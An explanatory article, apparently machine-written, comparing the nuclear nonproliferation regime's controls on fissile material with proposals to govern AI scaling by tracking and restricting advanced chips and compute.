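# Nuclear nonproliferation's layered controls as a model for governing AI scaling

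## What is the nuclear regime, and why compare AI scaling with it?

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the collection of treaties, inspections, export rules and penalties through which governments try to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. Governments built it piece by piece from the 1950s onwards, and much of it restricts or tracks the inputs a state would need to build a bomb, before any bomb exists. Developers of artificial intelligence have reached today's most capable models largely by scaling, which means training models with more and more computation. Scaling also requires inputs, including specialised chips, electricity and a great deal of money. Since 2023, politicians, company heads and researchers have asked whether governments could control those inputs in a similar way. Governing a technology by restricting or monitoring what its makers need is called input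 control.

### How a state gets a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Fissile material can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split more nuclei. A state can't mine either material ready for use, so it has to make it, buy it or steal it. There are two established ways to make it.

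The uranium route starts with mined uranium, which contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so engineers separate them using the tiny difference in their mass. They usually turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the lighter molecules gather slightly nearer the centre. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a chain. This process of raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, uranium counts as "highly enriched" from 20%, and weapon designers prefer about 90%. The same type of centrifuge can reach all of these levels, which is why civilian enrichment plants worry neighbouring countries.

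The plutonium route requires a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 within days. Operators then remove the used fuel and let it cool. In a step called reprocessing, they dissolve it in acid and extract the plutonium chemically. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, separating them is simpler than enrichment. But used fuel is lethally radioactive, so operators have to handle it remotely behind thick shielding, and a reactor is hard to hide.

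The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, followed both routes at once, using uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The amounts are small; the IAEA uses thresholds of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Once a state has the material, it still has to design the weapon, machine its parts and find a way to deliver it.

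### The parts of the regime

No single body runs the whole. It has five main parts:

- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and every other member renounces them, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament.
- The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the methods: accounting for declared material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.
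- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which supplier states set up after India's nuclear test of 1974 to agree on common export rules for nuclear goods, and later for "dual-use" goods that serve ordinary industry as well.
- Physical protection: the guards, vaults and transport rules that keep nuclear material from thieves and saboteurs.
- Sanctions, which the UN Security Council or individual governments impose on a state that breaks the rules.

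The nuclear regime divides its work among several bodies, which matters for anyone who wants to copy it. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the NPT contains the commitments and the IAEA checks compliance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states and the NSG apply export controls, which the IAEA cannot use as an enforcement tool. The IAEA also cannot punish violators. It reports breaches to the Security Council, where, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes, states with a veto can shield themselves or their allies. An "IAEA for AI", taken literally, would therefore check compliance and report breaches, but leave export controls and punishment to other bodies.

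### What a training run consumes

An AI model of the kind in question is a very large set of numbers, its model weights. Training adjusts those numbers, little by little, until the model predicts its training data well: usually the next fragment of a text, with later rounds of training that reward it for solving tasks. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this takes. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives it as

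C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of text fragments, called tokens, in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (a processor built for training or running large models in data centres) that came out in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper, and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. A single H100 would need some 25 years for GPT-3, and a thousand of them nine days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, about three hundred times larger, would occupy 100,000 such chips for a month.

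Developers pay for runs of that size because the returns have been unusually predictable. Researchers describe them with "scaling laws". In a simple form, the prediction error L falls with compute as

L(C) ≈ L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

where L₀ is the error that no amount of training removes, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks the removable part of the error by the same factor. That is a law about prediction error, however, and not about usefulness. Models with lower error have generally turned out better at mathematics, programming and much else, but the formula does not tell anyone which skill will appear at which size.

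*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for American national security policy, makes the boldest case for compute. It reports a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks, and scaling laws that have held over fifteen orders of magnitude. The correlation probably overstates the effect of compute somewhat, because larger training runs have also tended to be later ones, with better data and methods. Better methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, so a given capability takes less compute each year.

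A training run consumes chips, electric power, capital, data and methods. Chips and power stations are physical things that people can count, and capital leaves a trail in company accounts. Data and methods are information, which people can copy or carry away in their heads. Hendrycks and his co-authors base their plan on this difference. Because compute is physical, governments can know where it is, and the plan calls on states "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the same difference to answer the objection that AI is only intangible software. It argues that this may be true of the finished model, but making one takes hugely expensive equipment and energy.

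The reply is sound within its limits, and it also restricts the comparison to how bombs and models are made. Fissile material stays in the bomb, whereas chips can be reused once a training run ends, and the model they produce is a file. The comparison is strongest if chips are a chokepoint, an input that every route needs, that few can supply and that is hard to replace.

### Who drew the comparison, and what for

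The comparison became common in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman also cited the IAEA in Senate testimony that May. The Commission licenses US power plants to prevent accidents, whereas the IAEA inspects countries to keep them from building bombs.

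Others compare AI development with the Manhattan Project to argue for going faster. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that a commission advising the US Congress recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" the following February. Gibbons thinks such framings are misdirecting policy, though she grants that the comparison shows one real danger, the concentration of enormous decisions in the hands of single individuals.

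Public figures still compare AI with nuclear technology. In September 2026, AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate for secretary-general wanted AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are. Guterres now makes a vaguer comparison. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked the Security Council in November for common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods to verify risks, and independent oversight. He named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies that earned trust because their makers had to answer for them. His argument draws on safety regulation and has little to do with limits on who may own nuclear weapons.

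Many people think comparing AI with nuclear technology is a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the analogy encourages unrealistic hopes of controlling the spread of models. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* prefers civil aviation as a model, because governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, is wary of both the comparison's supporters and its critics. In her account, President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which proposed the agency, aimed to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development legitimate despite its risks and to shape the emerging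 world order. Over the years, governments adopted the instruments that states would agree to rather than the most foolproof ones. Röhrlich expects this history to offer lessons but not a blueprint.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is the fullest survey of how scholars use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or proposed only that existing treaties cover military AI. That left 43 studies, which she sorted into four problem areas.

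One group of comparisons covers the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed plans for international control. Toby Ord, for instance, infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that secrecy would give an AI project little extra time for safety work. A second group covers international security and strategy: races, deterrence, and the denial of key inputs to outsiders. The third covers international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model and verification is a persistent concern. The fourth and newest covers domestic safety regulation, with power-plant licensing, liability law and incident reporting as precedents. Input control appears in both the second and third groups, in part because researchers who doubted that software could be verified looked for something physical to verify.

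Hatz's main finding is that the analogy is useful in several ways that don't require the two technologies to be alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help specify how AI rivalry differs from nuclear rivalry. It also offers a warning from the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. One study in her set blames Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance, which is an argument against AI schemes that lock in one country's lead. Finally, the analogy widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because serious statesmen once considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence. On this view, listing the differences between uranium and software refutes only the use of the analogy as a template.

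I<br>

t matters here how she chose the studies. A search for works that draw lessons from the nuclear case, minus those that make no recommendations, will mostly return people who found the nuclear case worth the trouble. Her finding shows what the analogy can do in their hands, and is weaker evidence that it does more good than harm among politicians. Many of the 43 are critical all the same, above all of the "IAEA for AI". Hatz also sees the fashion moving, from the 1940s in the early studies to the IAEA and the NPT in later ones, and suspects that the most relevant precedent may change faster than researchers can publish.

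### Three aims that the comparison blurs

People who call for "an NPT for AI" can want quite different things. They may want to stop dangerous technology from spreading to new actors, limit the actors who are already ahead, or make everyone's activity visible so that no government has to guess what the others are building.

Nonproliferation mainly serves to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and to make nuclear activity visible. The NPT and the export rules exist to prevent new nuclear powers. Safeguards provide the visibility, but with a large gap. Members without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under inspection, while the five recognised weapon states choose which civilian facilities to offer. The NPT obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no numerical limit on those five states' arsenals and no deadline. The world's stockpile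 grew from roughly 38,000 warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, to about 70,000 in 1986. Separate agreements between Washington and Moscow capped the largest arsenals, mostly by counting missiles, bombers and warheads.

Rinaldi (2026) concludes in *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA* that nonproliferation never ended the prospect of nuclear war, but that governments could still remove the uncertainty about who is building AI and what it can do.

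Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish the aims more clearly than most. Between rival great powers they rely on deterrence, in which a state that bids for AI dominance should expect the others to sabotage its project. They propose denying chips to "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They are imprecise in crediting the NPT with keeping fissile material from terrorists. The NPT binds states, and governments dealt with terrorists mainly through physical protection and a 2004 Security Council resolution.

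Other proposals mix the aim of limiting a technology's spread with that of restraining its leaders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* takes the NPT and the IAEA as its first precedent, but a pause would bind the leaders, which the NPT did least. According to Regroup Playbook, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced development, which would also bind the leaders. Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent for this, and it too depended on each side being able to check the other's compliance. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that limits on AI will likewise fail without the means to verify them.

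The aims also require very different things of the governments that would run a system of input control. The United States can refuse to export chips without changing anything at home. To make activity visible, it would have to report on its own data centres and let others check the reports. To limit the leaders, it would have to hold back its own companies and trust that China was doing the same.

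## Why did fissile material become the decisive chokepoint?

Governments will accept burdens of that kind only if the input they control decides whether anyone can build the thing at all. For nuclear weapons that input is fissile material. The case for it is older than the NPT, the IAEA and the NSG, and it has four steps:

1. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material.
2. Nature provides almost none in usable form.
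3. Making it takes large, specialised plants.
4. Knowledge of how a bomb works spread much faster than the ability to make the material.

If all four conditions hold, a government that wants to prevent a bomb can watch the plants that make fissile material and worry less about what foreign physicists know.

### Everything starts with uranium

In January 1946, the US government asked five consultants whether international control of atomic energy was possible. The board was chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that the problem had boundaries because atomic energy required uranium. Control would be vastly harder, they wrote, if people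 could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

The board knew of perhaps a dozen kinds of nuclei that could be split, but uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can be turned into bomb material in a reactor, but only with uranium to start the process. The board therefore wanted rules for thorium too, in case some uranium escaped the controls. That December, the UN's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) likewise stated that no raw materials other than uranium and thorium were known.

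The board's members wrongly thought that fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, would not be possible on earth for the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Their conclusion still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

Uranium ore proved less useful as a place to apply controls. The board had hoped to begin at the mines because rich deposits seemed to form only under special geological conditions, but it also expected prospectors to find many more of them, and they did. Today's inspectors largely pass over the mines. The standard safeguards agreement exempts mining and ore processing, and the full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment (IAEA, 2022). The scarce materials are plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces, and uranium that has already been enriched in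 uranium-235.

### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The accounts of the Manhattan Project show how much harder the material was to produce than the design. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the spending to the end of 1945, site by site, from the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Grouped by purpose, it looks like this:

| Purpose | Million dollars at the time | Share |
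|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,005 | 53% |
| Other costs at Oak Ridge (headquarters, utilities, a laboratory) | 183 | 10% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
| Special raw materials and heavy water | 130 | 7% |
| Los Alamos, the weapon laboratory | 74 | 4% |
| Other research, and government overhead | 107 | 6% |
| Total | 1,890 | |

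The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, attributes some 80% of the project's spending to fissile-material plants. The enrichment plants and Hanford alone account for 74%, and including the rest of Oak Ridge raises the share to 84%. Even on the narrower count, the project spent about 19 dollars on making material for every dollar it spent at Los Alamos.

That ratio probably overstates what a later state would face. The Americans were in a hurry and did not know which method would work, so they pursued three enrichment technologies and plutonium production in parallel, according to the National Park Service. A state that already knows which method works needs only one. Money is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since Los Alamos had many of the best physicists of the time at government salaries. Still, more than sixty years later, with far cheaper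 methods available, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* called producing the material the most difficult step in making a nuclear weapon.

Wellerstein also notes that nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's money went on building and equipping plants rather than running them. The United States had paid for a production system, so the next bomb would cost far less than the first. Controls on fissile material therefore have most effect before a plant exists or while inspectors can still watch it. A state with a working plant that nobody supervises has already passed the chokepoint.

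### Why secrecy could not do the job

Barnard and colleagues thought the alternative, keeping the science secret, was hopeless because competent scientists all over the world already knew the principal findings. The committee that had appointed them, under Dean Acheson of the State Department, estimated that if a country had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years, telling it everything diplomats would need to discuss the plan might save it as much as a year. The estimate did not cover sharing engineering know-how or how to construct the bomb itself, which the committee wanted to withhold until later.

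Wellerstein also distinguishes knowledge of the physics from the ability to produce fissile material. Physicists in many countries understood chain reactions and the basic ideas of enrichment before August 1945. The official American account, published that month, focused on the physics because little of it was secret, and revealed little about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the large production plants. He gives Germany as an example. Its scientists were wrong about several things but not hopelessly far behind, yet the country never came close to industrial production.

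Production know-how does spread, but more slowly. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. He still needed special steels, precision parts and years of work to make the machines run, which gave other governments evidence to look for and time to find it. The chokepoint delayed the spread of the bomb and made it visible, but the argument for it was never that it would stop the spread permanently.

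### What a significant quantity is

To guard a material, inspectors have to decide how much of it matters. The thresholds of 8 and 25 kilograms are two of the IAEA's "significant quantities", each the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the making of a bomb cannot be ruled out. The main values are:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
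| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

The uranium figures in the second and third rows count only the uranium-235, not the total weight of the uranium. Reactor fuel enriched to 5% contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in every 1.5 tonnes of uranium. The value for low-enriched uranium is three times that for highly enriched uranium because the IAEA regards low-enriched uranium as "indirect-use" material, which a state would first have to enrich further.

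Inspectors use these numbers to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect. The numbers include an allowance for material lost in processing, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses, the amounts that will sustain a chain reaction. George Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds that people also misread them as the minimum needed for a bomb, though a state with less than 8 kilograms of plutonium may still be able to build one.

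The main criticism is that the values are too high. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the lower number is right for a capable state, an inspector could meet the IAEA's goal and still miss enough material for a weapon. Moore calls this an arguable "hole" in the system. The agency has nonetheless kept its uranium values since its first glossary in 1980, partly because stricter values would cost more. By Moore's estimate, halving the plutonium value would require inspections about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of funds. Member states would have to fund the extra inspections and accept them at their own facilities.

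These quantities are small compared with the world's stocks. In mid-2008 the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated those stocks at 1,670 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, give or take 300 tonnes, and about 500 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of the uncertainty came from Russia, which had not declared its Cold War production. If that uranium was weapons grade, the margin of error alone came to more than 10,000 significant quantities. Inspectors can look for a missing 25 kilograms only where a state has opened its records to them, and the states with the most material have given the least access.

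### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to weapons grade

Most of the effort in enriching uranium comes at the beginning, which complicates attempts to separate civilian from military use. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, shows why. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms leaves 7 in 140, or 5%. Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20%. Reaching about 90% then requires removing only 27 more.

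Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The standard formula is

SWU = P × V(x_p) + T × V(x_t) − F × V(x_f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

where F, P and T are the kilograms of feed, product and waste, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, works through the case of uranium at 93%, from natural uranium with 0.7% and waste with 0.3%. Each kilogram of product takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and 202 SWU. If the plant starts instead with fuel at 5%, it needs 19.7 kilograms of feed and only 58 SWU, so 71% of the work is already done. The table gives his results for 5% and 60%, and the same calculation for 4% and 20%.

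| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in process per kg of final product | Share of the separative work done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 kg | 0% |
| 4% | 25 kg | 66% |
| 5% | 19.7 kg | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 1.55 kg | 97% |
| 93% | 1 kg | 100% |

NTI and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both estimate that enriching uranium to 20% takes about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The percentage varies slightly with assumptions about waste, but most of the work still comes before 20%.

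These figures, however, measure only isotope separation. They leave out the work of turning the product into metal and building a weapon. They are also per kilogram, so a laboratory sample enriched to 60% brings nobody close to a bomb, but a large stock can. According to Holdren, a leaked IAEA report put Iran's holdings at 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the American strikes of June 2025. That stock contains about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and nearly all the separative work has already been done.

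Better machines have also made enrichment harder to detect. The Manhattan Project's plants were enormous, and the project used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the United States, according to a count by Cameron Reed on Wellerstein's page. Holdren calculates that enriching the fuel for one large power reactor takes about 2,900 modern centrifuges and roughly 2 megawatts, about a five-hundredth of the reactor's output. Barnard and colleagues had expected that separation plants would quite probably always be huge and use a lot of power, but they cautioned that this was "not a law of nature".

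### Who drew the line at 20%

The same centrifuges can enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade, so somebody has to decide how much enrichment is acceptable. The usual limit is 20%, but uranium becomes less practical for weapons gradually as enrichment falls, with no sudden change at that point.

Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the 20% limit to a 1954 American memorandum. The United States wanted to export research reactors under Atoms for Peace, with fuel of "less than weapons grade". Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that nobody had officially defined that term. He proposed to treat uranium enriched up to 10% as no concern in any amount, and to allow enrichment between 10% and 20% if each country's total stayed under a cap. The 20% ceiling was a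 compromise, since reactors could run on fuel at that level without losing much performance.

The compromise lasted four years, and the limits then changed while the physics stayed the same. In 1958 the United States dropped the limit and began exporting weapons-grade uranium for research reactors, sending almost 18 tonnes abroad by 1978. That year, worried about proliferation, it started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels to replace the weapons-grade uranium. The 20% ceiling came back, but Hafstad's cap on each country's total did not.

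The 20% enrichment limit is under pressure again because some new reactor designs work best with fuel close to it. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that many would use uranium just below the limit, which it considers the riskiest choice. The US government has set aside $2.7 billion to subsidise production of enriched uranium, including this kind. Röhrlich finds that most proliferation crises have involved disagreement over where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins. The NPT does little to settle such disputes because it sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a state can enrich uranium well beyond what its reactors need and still describe the work as peaceful.

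To avoid such arguments, Barnard and colleagues proposed that an international authority own the mines and run the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. They judged that no single checkpoint would be reliable enough and that every stage from ore to weapon needed some control. Inspecting nationally owned plants would not suffice, since one estimate called for 300 inspectors at a single enrichment plant. Governments never agreed to the proposal. Under the NPT, states keep their plants and inspectors have to establish what they do with the material.

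The board hoped to leave some reactors under national control by "denaturing" their fuel, or mixing in a substance that made it unsuitable for weapons. A follow-up statement to the board's report, usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, cautioned that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. The board had expected the boundary between safe and dangerous activities to shift, and wanted an authority with enough expertise to keep redrawing it.

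### Seven questions to ask of any input

The nuclear case suggests a test for other technologies, including AI. Fissile material did not pass every part of it equally well.

| Question | Answer for fissile material |
|---|---|
| Is the input necessary? | Yes. Every nuclear weapon needs it. |
| Is it scarce? | Yes in usable form, although uranium ore is fairly common. |
| Is it hard to substitute? | Yes. Uranium and plutonium can replace each other, but nothing else has replaced both. |
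| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, by weight and isotope, where they have access. Old military stocks are poorly known. |
| Can outsiders detect its production? | Reactors and the early enrichment plants, fairly well. Small centrifuge plants, much less so. |
| Do only a few make it? | Yes, although the number has grown since 1945. |
| Is the amount needed stable? | Largely. Official plutonium thresholds differ by a factor of two. |

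These questions matter for different reasons. An input that is necessary and has no substitute gives a government power over the final product, but only if it can reach the suppliers, which is easier when there are few. Inspectors use measurement to check whether a declared stock is complete, and detection to find plants that nobody declared. A rule stays useful for longer when the technical requirements are stable. A threshold of 8 kilograms would soon be of little use if the amount needed for a bomb halved every year.

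A material works as a chokepoint only if it is necessary, hard to replace and possible to control. Air is necessary for life and has no substitute, but no one could ration it. Centrifuges weakened the nuclear regime by making the production of fissile material easier to hide, even though weapons still required it just as much.

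## Do AI chips play the part that fissile material played?

The idea that governments could control AI chips much as they control uranium draws heavily on an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), which compares the two production chains. Mines and mills turn ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, and enrichment plants turn that into material for reactors or bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some capability threshold. Every stage is slow, difficult and expensive, so outsiders can monitor it. Sastry and colleagues imagine a system that tracks chips from the factory to the data centre, with serial numbers, tamper-proofing and inspections.

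The seven questions about fissile material give a more mixed result for chips:

| Question | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input necessary? | Yes | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Is it scarce? | Yes, in usable form | Yes for the newest chips, because few factories can make them |
| Is it hard to substitute? | Yes | Partly. More chips of a weaker kind, or better methods, can stand in |
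| Can inspectors measure it? | Yes, where they have access | They can count chips. Finding out what the chips computed is harder |
| Can outsiders detect its production? | Large plants, yes. Small centrifuge plants, much less so | Advanced factories, yes. A crate of finished chips, hardly at all |
| Do only a few make it? | Yes | Yes, with one to three firms at several steps |
| Is the amount needed stable? | Largely | No |

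### Is a chip more like uranium or a centrifuge?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat chips like enriched uranium. They also argue that compute shapes what an AI system can do much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. The nuclear half of that comparison is weak. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb held only about 6 kilograms of plutonium but reached roughly 21,000 tons, because its designers had found a much better way to use the material.

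In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues give a more accurate comparison. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. This comparison fits better because training does not use chips up. A developer can use the same chips for four 90-day training runs a year, one straight after another.

The distinction matters for designing controls, because an inspector who counts machines can estimate how fast somebody could make something, but learns little about what they have already made. Nuclear analysts deal with this by estimating "breakout time", the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Holdren's figures for separative work allow a rough example. One significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) if the plant starts from natural uranium. A thousand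 centrifuges that each do 5 SWU a year would need 13 months. If they started from reactor fuel enriched to 5%, they would need less than four months.

The equivalent for a training run is

days = C / (n × p × u × 86,400)

where C is the training compute, n the number of chips, p the operations each can do per second, u the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and 86,400 the number of seconds in a day. Someone with half the chips needs twice as long. A small stock is therefore no guarantee against a large run, only against a quick one.

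Centrifuges also need uranium, which gives the nuclear regime a second thing to control. A hidden centrifuge hall produces nothing without feed material, and inspectors at a declared one can weigh what goes in and what comes out. Training data is mostly text, images and computer code, which developers can copy. Chip controls would therefore have to do alone what the nuclear regime does by controlling both machines and material.

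In one respect, chips are easier to control than fissile material. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a state that has accumulated highly enriched uranium keeps its stockpile even if it can't get more. A data-centre chip works for some years, and newer models outclass it well before it fails, so cutting off a country's supply of new chips weakens its position over time.

### Can anything stand in for a chip?

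Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, find the nuclear analogy more misleading than helpful but grant one important similarity: advanced models require advanced chips, just as bombs require enrichment or reprocessing. The claim about chips is right for the largest models, all of which have been trained on advanced chips.

Substitution is easier with chips than with uranium, though, because uranium must reach a certain level of enrichment before it is usable in a weapon. Nobody can make a practical bomb from reactor fuel enriched to 5%, however much of it they collect. A slower chip, however, does the same arithmetic as a faster one. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of what the H100 does, so three A100s can replace one H100. The developer then needs more electricity and cabling and has to deal with more breakdowns. Sastry and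 colleagues compare operations per watt to the level of enrichment, and both do measure quality. But a government that denies a rival the best chips raises the rival's costs, perhaps by a lot, and the rival can still get the same result.

### How few companies make them

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University makes the most quoted claim about supply, that the AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. He says each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies.

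The range of 6 to 59 also appears in the appendix by Sastry and colleagues, who make a slightly weaker claim about chips, that "some steps" have a single company. They credit the range to Doyle (2019), *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation*, a 480-page handbook, but give no page number. There can't have been much earlier research to support it. Viski and Stewart (2018), in *The Changing Architecture of Nuclear Trade*, told an IAEA symposium that no comprehensive study had yet established how widely these goods are produced. Their own study, at King's College London, covered 26 technologies, from simple commodities to precision parts. *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016), also from King's College London, gave approximate numbers of producers for some listed goods, but only in countries outside the NSG. The range may come from the King's College London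 research, though Sastry and colleagues cite only the handbook. At best, it describes the market of the late 2010s.

More seriously, the range does not describe fissile material. The NSG's dual-use list covers goods such as vacuum pumps, high-strength steel and machine tools, which a state would buy to build an enrichment plant. The fair comparison for a maker of AI chips is a company that enriches uranium. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment: Rosatom of Russia, Urenco (British, German and Dutch), Orano of France and CNNC of China. Chip production is somewhat more concentrated than enrichment at the steps with the fewest suppliers, and about equally concentrated at the others.

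Belfield's figure of one to three companies still describes several steps well, going by the state of the industry in 2025:

| Step | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML of the Netherlands |
| Manufacturing the most advanced processors | TSMC of Taiwan, with Samsung and Intel some way behind. SMIC of China makes less advanced ones with older machines |
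| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia has most of the market. AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others also design them |

Design is the exception, and controls are least useful there because most designers depend on the same few manufacturers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a monitor would need to cover fewer than 20 factories.

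Scarcity matters as well as the number of makers. Viski and Stewart call an item a "choke-point" good when supply falls well short of demand. AI chips have met that standard since about 2023, with customers waiting months for deliveries. But the shortage can end, since it gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand production. Samar Ansari warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which manufacturing is concentrated enough for controls to be built into the chips is already narrowing.

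Chip buyers are also far more varied than chip makers. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. By their figures, the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute, but private firms owned most of it and used it for ordinary business. An agency that tracked chips would have to deal with search companies, banks and film studios, whereas one that guards highly enriched uranium deals mainly with states and a modest number of licensed operators.

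### What a monitor could see

Chips are easy to count and have known speeds, so a monitor can work out the most computation a given stock could perform. A factory for advanced chips costs well over ten billion dollars and takes years to build, and nobody has hidden one. The same production lines also make phone processors, so a monitor would have to know which wafers were for AI chips.

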